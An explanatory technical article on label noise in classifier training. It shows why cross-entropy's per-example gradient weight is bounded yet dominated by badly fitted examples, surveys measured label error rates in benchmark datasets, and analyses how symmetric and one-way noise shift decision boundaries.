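# Why Cross-Entropy Training Gives Mislabelled Examples So Much Weight, and What Harm It Does

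## Cross-entropy training and wrong labels

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a classifier's training data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to cat, dog or truck. Developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how far the two disagree. It rises steeply as the model's probability for the attached label falls, so the examples the model fits worst have the most influence on the adjustment. Some of these examples are just hard, but others are mislabelled, and the model reproduces more of the labelling errors as it fits them better.

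### From a photograph to a loss

Suppose a neural network has to sort photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, and the input is a cat. The network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Say the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit *z* and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

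That gives 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, so here it is correct.

Cross-entropy (CE) depends on only one of the three numbers, the label probability p_y, which is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The loss is −log p_y, with the natural logarithm. If the label is "cat", the loss is 0.14. If an annotator mistakenly wrote "dog", the same photograph and the same output give a loss of 2.14, fifteen times as much. The formula is the same whether the label is true or false. A label probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.3 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Every further tenfold drop in p_y adds another 2.3, so the loss has no upper limit.

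Training means lowering the average of this loss over the training examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Each step computes how the loss changes with each parameter (the gradient), then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Using the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so each step uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained on 45,000 small photographs for 120 epochs, using mini-batches of 128, or about 350 steps per epoch. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" therefore pushes the dog logit up and the cat logit down 120 times. The size of each push depends on p_y, through the gradient of the loss.

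An example is badly fitted, or high-loss, when its p_y is low. The label may be wrong, or it may be right and the image hard to classify, such as a cat half hidden behind a sofa in bad light. We cannot tell which from the loss alone. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a recent relabelling by hand to measure how often labels were wrong in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photo benchmark with 1,000 classes. Overall, 11.1% of the images had a wrong label. A standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label, so most of its errors were on correctly labelled images. Of the 3.8% of images with the lowest average p_y across 66 classifiers, 58% had a wrong label.

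Wrong labels are therefore concentrated at the extreme, though a large minority of the labels there are right. Many of the correctly labelled images there are ambiguous, because they show several objects that each have an ImageNet class. These are validation images, which the networks had not trained on. The pattern can differ on training images, because a network can end up memorising their labels, including the wrong ones, and a memorised label no longer has a high loss.

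### Models of label noise

Researchers describe label noise with a transition matrix, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class *i* is given label *j*. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label. The noise rate, η, is the share of training labels that are wrong. The matrices below are invented for the cat, dog and truck example, and η is 0.2 in each case if the classes are equally common. For instance-dependent noise, the table shows only the cat images, half of them sharp and half blurred; dogs and trucks are as in the asymmetric case.

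| Noise | True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | dog | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| | truck | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Asymmetric | cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| | truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instance-dependent | cat, sharp photo | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| | cat, blurred photo | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |

Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability η, and each of the other K−1 classes is equally likely to replace it. Under asymmetric noise, the chance and direction of a flip depend on the true class, and labels usually flip to a similar class. Under instance-dependent noise, the probabilities can also vary from one input to the next. The two cat rows at the bottom of the table average to exactly the asymmetric row for cats, so a class-level matrix doesn't show the difference between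 them. For a blurred cat, "dog" is the more likely label, so collecting more labels for blurred cats would only confirm the mistake.

Human errors look like this last kind. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10, which are 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Using hypothesis tests, they found that the errors depend on the image as well as on its class. The best single-matrix description of the errors is a mixture of the symmetric and asymmetric patterns, in which most of a class's wrong labels fall in one or a few similar classes (trucks and automobiles, for instance) and the rest are spread thinly over the others.

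"Symmetric noise" can refer to either of two ways of corrupting labels, so the same stated noise rate can mean different shares of wrong labels. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) describes both. In the first, the experimenter picks a fraction of the labels and changes each to a different class, so the stated fraction is the share of wrong labels. In the second, the experimenter redraws the picked labels from all the classes, and because some draws return the true label, the share of wrong labels is lower than the stated fraction. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) used the second method in their main experiments and reported results for the first in an appendix.

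*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that redrawing each label with probability *p* from all C classes gives a noise rate of (C−1)p/C. With ten classes, a stated 40% means 36% wrong labels, and a stated 90% means 81%. With a hundred classes the stated and actual rates are nearly equal, while with two classes the actual rate is half the stated one. Some papers don't make clear whether they redrew from all classes or excluded the true one. Zhang and Sabuncu define the noise with the true class excluded, but their description of how they generated it would fit either method.

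The stated rate of asymmetric noise can also be misleading. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10, which Zhang and Sabuncu followed, relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats, each with a fixed probability. This affects only five of the ten classes, so a stated rate of 40% means that 40% of the labels in those five classes are wrong, but only 20% of all labels. On CIFAR-100, the recipe relabels examples from all 100 classes, moving each class to the next one in a circle, so the stated rate is the overall rate.

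### The standard experiment

Measuring the effect of wrong labels requires knowing which labels are wrong. Experimenters therefore usually start with a dataset whose labels are almost all correct, most often CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They flip some of the training labels according to one of the matrices above, train a network on the altered data as usual, and then test it on images with their true labels. Zhang and Sabuncu also held back a tenth of the training data for validation and left the noise in it, since someone with a noisy dataset would rarely have a clean part to validate on. They repeated each run five times with new label noise and new initial weights.

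Overall training accuracy is nearly useless for measuring memorisation. At a 40% noise rate, a network that had learned the true classes perfectly would agree with only 60% of its training labels, while one that had memorised every error would score 100%. It is more informative to split the training set into clean and mislabelled subsets and follow each over the epochs. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) did this in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* for a ResNet-34, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. On the clean subset, they counted predictions as right or wrong. On the mislabelled subset, they counted how often the network predicted the true class, a third class, or the wrong label it had been given, which they treated as memorisation.

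Zhang and Sabuncu instead tracked the average label probability on each subset. This is closer to what the loss depends on, since p_y can rise a lot before the predicted class changes.

How much harm wrong labels appear to do depends heavily on which epoch a paper reports. Test accuracy under label noise often peaks partway through training and then falls, so a paper can report the best epoch or the last one. In their main comparison, Zhang and Sabuncu reported the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, which leaves out any later damage. Neither choice is wrong, but a best-epoch figure from one paper is not comparable with a last-epoch figure from another.

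Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, applied the same design to two newer networks pretrained on ImageNet, a small vision transformer and a modern convolutional network. They trained both further with plain cross-entropy for 40 epochs, saving each network at five points. By the last epoch, the networks predicted the wrong label for 99–100% of the mislabelled images in the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pretraining on about a million other images evidently does not stop a network from fitting the errors if training goes on long enough.

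### How common wrong labels are

Experimenters choose their noise rates, which may differ from those in real datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known audit of real labels. It used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels in ten popular image, text and audio benchmarks, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 3.3% of the labels were wrong, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

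ImageNet gives a clearer idea of how far below the true error rate such a bound can be. Northcutt and colleagues found 5.8% of its validation labels wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 12%, after trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. That includes the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes, for which no label could be right. A third of the images have more than one valid label, which makes errors harder to judge. By Guo's count, an older relabelling gives a still higher error rate of 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so judgements about which labels are wrong are themselves somewhat noisy.

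These audits cover test and validation labels, but it is wrong training labels that harm training. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) covers training labels too. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, and 320,000 of those pages are for training. Larson and Leach reviewed every page and found about 10.5% mislabelled, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. Symmetric noise could not produce such a wide range. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own definitions, and part of the 10.5% may reflect those definitions.

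| Dataset | Labels examined | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | test | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | test | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| IMDB (film reviews) | test | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | test | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | all, estimated from a sample | 10.1% | Northcutt and colleagues |
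| RVL-CDIP (scanned documents) | all | about 10.5% | Larson and Leach |
| ImageNet | validation | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| Food-101N (web photos) | web labels | 18.4% | Li, Fan and colleagues |
| Clothing1M (shopping sites) | verified subset | about 38% | Wei and colleagues |

Labels taken straight from the web are wrong most often. The error rate of crowd labels depends heavily on how one collects them. In the CIFAR-10 relabelling by Wei and colleagues, a single worker was wrong on about 18% of images, and a majority vote of three reduced that to 9%. Their "worst" set reaches 40% because they deliberately picked a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, so it is more a stress test than an estimate of ordinary human error. Li, Fan and colleagues had crowd workers label the CIFAR-10 test images and found only 5.1% of labels wrong when they drew one annotator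 per image at random. Many papers include symmetric noise at 60% or 80%, which is well above any rate in the table.

Does the weight that cross-entropy gives to badly fitted examples explain why networks learn to reproduce wrong labels? How much does this weighting reduce accuracy on correctly labelled data, at the noise rates and with the kinds of error found in real datasets?

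## How hard each example pulls on the model

A step of gradient descent depends on how steeply the loss changes with the parameters, not on how large the loss is. So although the wrong label "dog" gave fifteen times the loss of the right label for the photograph of the cat, it need not pull fifteen times as hard on the network. We can find the slope of the loss with the chain rule, working from the loss to p_y, then to the logits, and then to the parameters.

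### From the loss to the logits

The loss is L = −log p_y, and its derivative with respect to the label probability is

dL/dp_y = −1/p_y

At a p_y of 0.5 the slope is −2, and at 0.01 it is −100. It has no limit as p_y approaches zero.

Training cannot set p_y directly, though, but only through the logits. Applying the quotient rule to the softmax formula gives one derivative for the logit of the labelled class, and another for the logit of any other class *j*:

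∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y − p_y² = p_y(1 − p_y)

∂p_y/∂z_j = −p_y p_j

Raising another class's logit lowers p_y, because the probabilities sum to one. The expression p_y(1 − p_y) peaks at 0.25, when p_y is 0.5, and falls towards zero as p_y approaches 0 or 1. When p_y is tiny, a small change in the logits barely changes it.

Multiplying the slope of the loss by the slope of softmax gives the gradient at the logits:

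∂L/∂z_y = −(1/p_y) · p_y(1 − p_y) = p_y − 1

∂L/∂z_j = −(1/p_y) · (−p_y p_j) = p_j

The 1/p_y has cancelled, and both lines fit into one expression for the gradient, p − y. Here p is the list of class probabilities and y is the label in one-hot form, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest.

For the cat photograph, p was (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) for cat, dog and truck. With the label "cat", the gradient is (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016). With the label "dog", it is (0.867, −0.883, 0.016), so training pushes the dog logit up about as hard as it pushes the cat logit down.

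The example weight is the L1 norm of this gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The labelled class contributes 1 − p_y, and the other classes together contribute the same amount, because their probabilities sum to 1 − p_y. The weight is therefore 2(1 − p_y), which ranges from 0 when the model gives the label a probability of 1 to 2 when it gives the label a probability of 0. For the cat photograph, the weight is 0.27 with the right label and 1.77 with the wrong one. The wrong label makes the weight between six and seven times as large, a much smaller increase than the fifteenfold difference in loss.

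### From the logits to the parameters

Each logit depends on all or most of the network's parameters. The Jacobian, J, is the table of these dependencies, with one row per class and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one parameter. The chain rule gives the gradient that training actually uses:

∇_θ L = Jᵀ(p − y) = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇_θ z_k

Here θ stands for the parameters. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) wrote the gradient in the form on the right, as a sum over classes of the error on each class times the gradient of that class's logit. For a given photograph and state of the network, J is the same whether the annotator wrote "cat" or "dog", so a labelling error affects the step only through p − y.

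### Two readings of one gradient

Papers on label noise describe this weighting in two ways that look contradictory. Zhang and Sabuncu stopped the chain rule at the probability and wrote the parameter gradient as

∇_θ L = −(1/p_y) ∇_θ p_y

They concluded that cross-entropy implicitly gives more weight to examples with a low p_y, which helps on clean data but leads to overfitting when labels are wrong. Taken alone, the factor 1/p_y suggests that a single mislabelled example could outweigh the rest of its batch.

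Wang, Hua and colleagues objected in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) that this leaves out the softmax. They measured the gradient at the logits, where back-propagation into the rest of the network begins, and got a weight of 2(1 − p_y), which never exceeds 2.

Both formulas are exact, and they describe the same gradient. The apparent conflict comes from ∇_θ p_y, which itself contains a factor of p_y:

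∇_θ p_y = p_y Jᵀ(y − p)

As p_y falls, 1/p_y grows and ∇_θ p_y shrinks in the same proportion. In the table below, the weight is twice the product of the two columns before it.

| p_y | Loss | 1/p_y | p_y(1 − p_y) | Weight 2(1 − p_y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.0475 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 50 | 0.0196 | 1.96 |
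| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 0.0099 | 1.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.9998 |

When p_y falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the factor 1/p_y grows a hundredfold and the loss doubles, but the weight rises by only 1%. The weight levels off as p_y approaches zero, even though the loss keeps growing without limit.

The term 1/p_y matters because softmax is nearly flat where p_y is close to zero, and 1/p_y makes up for that flatness. Without it, as with mean absolute error, the worst-fitted examples would have almost no pull on the model. So Zhang and Sabuncu were right about which examples cross-entropy gives more weight and which term is responsible, but 1/p_y is not the relative weight of an example.

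In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) separated the two factors by treating cross-entropy as a base loss, −log p, whose slope is unbounded, combined with a softmax or sigmoid function, whose slope is bounded. In the two-class case, the slope of the combined loss never exceeds 1, so clipping it at 1 or above changes nothing. Capping only the 1/p_y factor at 10, however, would reduce the weight of an example with a p_y of 0.001 from 2 to 0.02.

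Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, found another way to reconcile the two readings. They defined a margin, Δ_y, as the labelled class's logit minus a smoothed maximum of the other logits:

Δ_y = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)

The gradient of this margin with respect to the logits has an L1 norm of 2, whatever the prediction. Cross-entropy's gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p_y). For the cat photograph labelled "dog", the margin's gradient is +1 for dog, −0.98 for cat and −0.02 for truck. Nearly all of the downward push falls on cat, the true class, because the network had given it most of the probability.

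The loss keeps growing after the pull has levelled off, so a high loss overstates how much an example affects the next step. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) measured this in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, while looking for ways to speed up training by choosing the most influential examples. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and, at regular intervals, computed the exact parameter gradient for images from a random set of 1,024. They tested two quicker-to-compute substitutes for the size of that gradient: the loss, and a bound based on the gradient at the network's last layer. The bound tracked the true size almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.002, against 0.017 for the loss. The loss was a good guide only where gradients were very small.

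The formulas predict this pattern. For a well-fitted example, −log p_y is almost equal to 1 − p_y (0.051 against 0.050 at a p_y of 0.95), so loss and weight are nearly proportional. As p_y falls, the loss grows faster than the weight. The ranking of examples by loss is more reliable than the proportions. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) includes a proof that, for the most common losses, ranking examples by loss gives the same order as ranking them by gradient norm.

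### A batch of ten

Suppose a mini-batch has ten examples from a ten-class problem, and one is mislabelled. At the start of training the network hasn't learned to tell the classes apart, so p_y is about 0.1 for every example. Each example then has a weight of about 1.8, out of a total of about 18. The mislabelled example has 10% of the total weight, the same as its share of the batch.

Later in training, the network has learned the classes but has not yet memorised the wrong label. The nine clean examples each have a p_y of 0.95 and a weight of 0.10, for a combined weight of 0.90. The mislabelled example has a p_y of 0.02 and a weight of 1.96, which is now about 69% of the total of 2.86.

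The mislabelled example's weight rose only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.96. Its share grew because the clean examples lost almost all their weight. Even if the network became completely certain that the label was wrong, the weight could rise only to 2 and the share would stay at 69%. Measuring by the loss or by 1/p_y would overstate the mislabelled example's pull, giving it 89% or 84% of the total, respectively.

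With the same two label probabilities, the share depends strongly on the noise rate η:

share = 0.98η / (0.98η + 0.05(1 − η))

At a noise rate of 1%, the mislabelled examples have 17% of the total weight. At about 5% they have half, and at 40% they have 93%. Even the modest error rates of ordinary datasets could therefore give wrong labels much of the total weight, if the network fits the clean examples this well and still does not fit the mislabelled ones. These percentages are based on invented values, and how closely real networks match those values would have to be measured.

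In practice, all examples do have roughly the same gradient norm in the first iterations, as Katharopoulos and Fleuret note. A randomly initialised network does not give every class exactly the same probability, but this makes little difference. Ou and Zhang derived an approximation for the average initial margin when the logits are independent normal variables. If the logits have a variance of 1, a typical p_y is about 0.07 with ten classes and 0.006 with a hundred, which gives weights of 1.86 and 1.99. Nearly every example therefore starts close to the maximum pull, and what happens next depends on which examples the network fits first.

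A hard but correctly labelled photograph with a p_y of 0.02 would also have 69% of the weight, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the label is correct. Researchers therefore use the size of p − y both to choose examples worth keeping and to find ones that may be mislabelled. Paul and colleagues scored examples by its Euclidean norm, averaged over ten training runs. A network trained on only the higher-scoring half of CIFAR-10 was as accurate as one trained on all of it. However, leaving out a small group with the very highest scores improved accuracy, and it helped more when the researchers had corrupted some of the labels. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) uses the same norm to find suspicious labels, after rescaling it within each class so that slowly learned classes don't look mislabelled as a whole.

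Unlike the L1 norm, the Euclidean norm depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, as well as on p_y. With ten classes, it can vary by about a third between two examples with the same p_y. It is largest when all the remaining probability is on one class, as happens when a network confidently recognises the true class of a mislabelled image. Switching norms makes little difference for the batch of ten, where the mislabelled example's share comes out between 69% and 75%.

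### Losses whose weights keep growing

Squared error in regression puts no such limit on the gradient. With a prediction *f*, a target *t* and the loss ½(f − t)², the gradient with respect to the prediction is f − t, which has the same form as p − y. But p − y is bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while a regression error can be any size.

Suppose a model trained with squared error predicts house prices and is off by £10,000 on each of nine houses. It correctly predicts that a tenth sold for £200,000, but a clerk has entered the price as £2,000,000. The typing error accounts for 95% of the total pull on the model. With one more zero, it would account for 99.5%, and its pull would be eleven times as large. Under cross-entropy, no example can outweigh twenty others that have a p_y of 0.95.

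Boosting offers a closer comparison. It is a family of methods that build a classifier out of many simple rules, adding one at a time and reweighting the examples before each addition. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, minimises an exponential loss. LogitBoost, a variant, minimises the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. *Advances in Boosting (Invited Talk)* (2013) points out that for both losses the example weights are proportional to the negative gradient, so they are comparable with the weights above.

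*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) compares the weight functions of AdaBoost and LogitBoost. The margin *m* is the classifier's score when the label is +1 and minus the score when the label is −1, so it is negative when the prediction disagrees with the label. AdaBoost's weight, exp(−m), grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, while LogitBoost's weight, 1/(1 + exp(m)), is never more than 1.

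Converting the margin into a label probability with the sigmoid function, p_y = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), shows how the two are related:

LogitBoost weight = 1 − p_y

AdaBoost weight = (1 − p_y)/p_y

The exponential loss keeps the factor of 1/p_y that cancels out of cross-entropy. If the ten examples came from a two-class problem with the same label probabilities, each clean example would have an AdaBoost weight of 0.053 and the mislabelled one a weight of 49, which is 99% of the total. If the mislabelled example's p_y were 0.0001, its weight would be about 10,000.

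Weights like these can leave a boosting algorithm depending on very little of its data. *Online Multiclass Boosting* (2017) gives this as a reason for preferring the logistic loss, though it also calls the choice somewhat subjective. Freund attributes LogitBoost's better tolerance of label noise to the limit on its weights, but random label noise can still make LogitBoost fail on some datasets. Cross-entropy is better described as mildly sensitive to each wrong label than as robust to them, and the small effects of many wrong labels can add up.

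### Feature size and direction

The ceiling of 2 applies at the logits, and the Jacobian still has to turn that into a change in the parameters. In the last layer of a network this is easy to follow. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers computed from the image. If *h* is the list of features and w_k the list of weights for class *k*, then z_k = w_k · h, and the gradient is

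∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

The Euclidean length of the whole last-layer gradient equals the length of p − y times the length of *h*, so at the same p − y, a photograph with a feature vector three times as long pulls three times as hard. An example with a p_y of 0.5 and a feature length of 30 pulls harder on the last layer than one with a p_y of 0.02 and a feature length of 10, even though its example weight is only about half as large.

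Menon and colleagues make the same point about linear classifiers, where the features are the raw inputs. They compare it with a known weakness of the Huber loss in regression, which limits the effect of an extreme target but not of an extreme input. A mislabelled example with unusually large inputs can therefore do far more damage to a linear model than one with the same p_y and ordinary inputs.

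In deep networks, feature size seems to matter less. Katharopoulos and Fleuret showed that the length of any layer's gradient is at most the product of the lengths of the layer's input, the matrix that carries the error back from the output, and the gradient at the last layer. They argued that normalisation layers and careful initialisation make the first two similar for all examples, so the last-layer gradient accounts for most of the variation. Their CIFAR-100 measurement supports this. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) relies on a similar bound at the logits. Paul and colleagues showed that the length of p − y alone is enough to approximate the gradient's length if the gradients of the different logits are roughly at right angles to one another and similar in size for all classes and examples. In their image networks, the approximation became accurate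 after a few epochs.

Direction is a harder problem for any argument based on weights. Weights add up as plain numbers, but gradients add up as vectors, so two examples with large weights can cancel. Suppose a batch contains ten copies of the cat photograph, nine labelled "cat" and one "dog". With the probabilities given earlier, the nine correct copies have a total weight of 2.40 and the mislabelled copy has 1.77, or 42% of the total. The ten gradients add up to (−0.33, 0.17, 0.16). The step still raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit, so the wrong label makes the step smaller but doesn't reverse it.

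If training continues until the network gives cat 0.9, dog 0.1 and truck 0, the mislabelled copy has half the weight. The ten gradients then sum to zero, so the network stops changing.

Mislabelled examples can also partly cancel one another. Suppose nine cat photographs with the same features all have wrong labels in a ten-class problem, and the network gives cat a probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. If all nine are labelled "dog", as can happen with asymmetric noise, they push the dog logit up by a combined 8.91. If each has a different wrong label, as is typical of symmetric noise, every wrong class gets a net upward push of only 0.91. In both cases the total weight is 17.82 and the cat logit is pushed down by 8.19. The cases differ in how much any single wrong class gains on the true one.

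Most images in a batch are different, of course, and then the effect of one on another depends on how similar they are to the network. In a linear last layer with fixed features, a step on one example changes the logits of another by an amount proportional to the dot product of their features. If the features are at right angles, nothing changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" (2025) gives the general version for deep networks. After a small step on one example, another example's log-probabilities change by roughly the learning rate times the product of three terms: y − p for the first example, a similarity term built from both examples' Jacobians, and a correction for the second example's current prediction. On handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for a similar-looking image of a 9 and hardly affected the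 prediction for a 0.

The length of an example's gradient limits its influence. Paul and colleagues proved a version of this: removing an example from a batch changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. A well-fitted example with a short gradient can't have much effect on the current step, but a badly fitted one may have a large effect, or its gradient may cancel against the rest of the batch. We can't tell which from its weight alone.

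## What cross-entropy aims at when labels are noisy

With ten copies of the cat photograph, nine labelled "cat" and one "dog", training stopped changing the network once it gave cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1, matching the shares of the two labels. The same result holds for whole datasets if the data is unlimited and the model can output any probabilities for any input. Real training never meets these conditions, but the ideal case shows how much harm wrong labels do apart from any harm caused by limited data or an inadequate model.

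At 32 by 32 pixels, a few photographs of cats and dogs look identical, so even a perfect classifier could give only probabilities for them. An image is "70% cat" if 70% of the images that look exactly like it show cats. We write g_k for this true probability of class *k*, and g̃_k for the probability that an annotator gives such an image label *k*. Without label noise, the two are equal.

### Strictly proper losses

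Averaged over all the labels that annotators would give to the same image, cross-entropy's gradient p − y becomes p − g̃, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the label probabilities. The average loss shows the same thing:

−Σ_k g̃_k log p_k = H(g̃) + KL(g̃ ‖ p)

The first term, the entropy of the labels, measures how unpredictable they are and doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the labels. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise.

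A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities of the outcome, and nowhere else. The idea comes from the grading of forecasts, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it back to at least 1952. Suppose a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her penalty is −log of the probability she gave to whatever happens. Given that belief, her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.61, if she announces 70%. It is 0.69 if she announces 50% and 0.76 if she announces 90%.

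In classification, the "outcome" is the label in the training set. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when its expected value is lowest only at the true conditional probabilities, whatever the data. So if the labels are noisy, cross-entropy leads the model to g̃ instead of g.

Squared error on the predicted probabilities is also strictly proper and has the same target. But when the model confidently contradicts an example's label, the gradient of squared error at the logits shrinks towards zero, while cross-entropy gives that example nearly the maximum weight. So in the ideal case, the weighting of badly fitted examples doesn't affect where training ends up. Accuracy depends on whether the most probable label for an input is still its most probable class.

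### Symmetric noise

Under symmetric noise, an image can get label *k* in two ways. Its true class is *k* and the annotator got it right, or its true class is something else and the error happened to land on *k*. With K classes, adding the two gives

g̃_k = (1 − η)g_k + (η/(K−1))(1 − g_k)

which Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, rearrange as

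g̃_k = (1 − ηK/(K−1)) g_k + η/(K−1)

Each class's probability is multiplied by one constant and then increased by another, and both constants are the same for all classes. With ten classes and η = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.556 and the addition is 0.044. If an image has probability 0.55 of being a cat and 0.45 of being a dog, its targets are 0.35 for cat, 0.294 for dog and 0.044 for each of the other eight classes. Cat still has the higher target, but the gap between cat and dog has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.056.

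| Noise rate η | Target for cat (true 0.55) | Target for dog (true 0.45) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.372 | 0.078 |
| 0.4 | 0.350 | 0.294 | 0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.075 | 0.081 | −0.006 |

The order stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive, which means η < (K−1)/K. That limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. At the limit, the right label is no more common than any particular wrong one, so the labels carry no information. Olmin and Lindsten prove that below the limit, the noisy target has the same decision boundaries as the clean one. Their proof also covers noise rates that vary from image to image, as long as the errors on each image are spread evenly over the wrong classes and every image's rate is below the limit.

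Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extend this to training. They show that if a network's probabilities converge to those of the noisy labels as the amount of training data grows, its accuracy converges to the best possible, with no correction for the noise. But for networks with more parameters than training examples, the proofs of convergence they rely on require a suitable initialisation, step size and number of training steps.

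Mislabelled examples can have most of the weight without making the predictions wrong. Suppose an image is certainly a cat, again with ten classes and η = 0.4. At the target, p is 0.6 for cat, so each correctly labelled copy has a weight of 0.8 and each mislabelled copy a weight of 1.91. The mislabelled copies are 40% of the copies but have 61% of the weight. The network still predicts "cat" because the pushes cancel, as they did for the ten copies of the photograph.

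### One-way noise

Suppose annotators label 40% of cats "dog" but never mislabel a dog. If an image has a 70% chance of being a cat, the probability that it is labelled "cat" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the probability that it is labelled "dog" is 0.58. A model that matches these label probabilities perfectly will classify the image as a dog.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the general formula for two classes. If *c* is the true probability of cat, ρ_cat the share of cats labelled "dog" and ρ_dog the share of dogs labelled "cat", then

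P(label "cat") = (1 − ρ_cat) c + ρ_dog (1 − c)

The boundary lies where this equals one half. Solving for *c* gives the threshold that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived in *Learning with Noisy Labels*:

c = (½ − ρ_dog) / (1 − ρ_cat − ρ_dog)

With one-way flips at 40%, the threshold is 0.5/0.6, so the model predicts "cat" only for images with at least an 83% chance of being a cat. If annotators also label 40% of dogs "cat", the threshold is 0.1/0.2, which is 50% again. The image with a 70% chance of being a cat then has a target of 0.54 for cat. With equally common classes, the two-way noise produces twice as many wrong labels as the one-way noise but doesn't move the boundary.

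How much one-way noise lowers accuracy depends on how many images have between a 50% and 83% chance of being a cat. If an image has a 70% chance of being a cat, calling it a dog is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. In the worst case, at the new boundary, it is wrong 83% of the time instead of 17%, or five times as often. An older formula by Lugosi, which Priebe and colleagues quote for the error under unequal flip rates, gives the same factor of five. An image that is certainly a cat is still classified correctly, because 60% of such images keep the right label.

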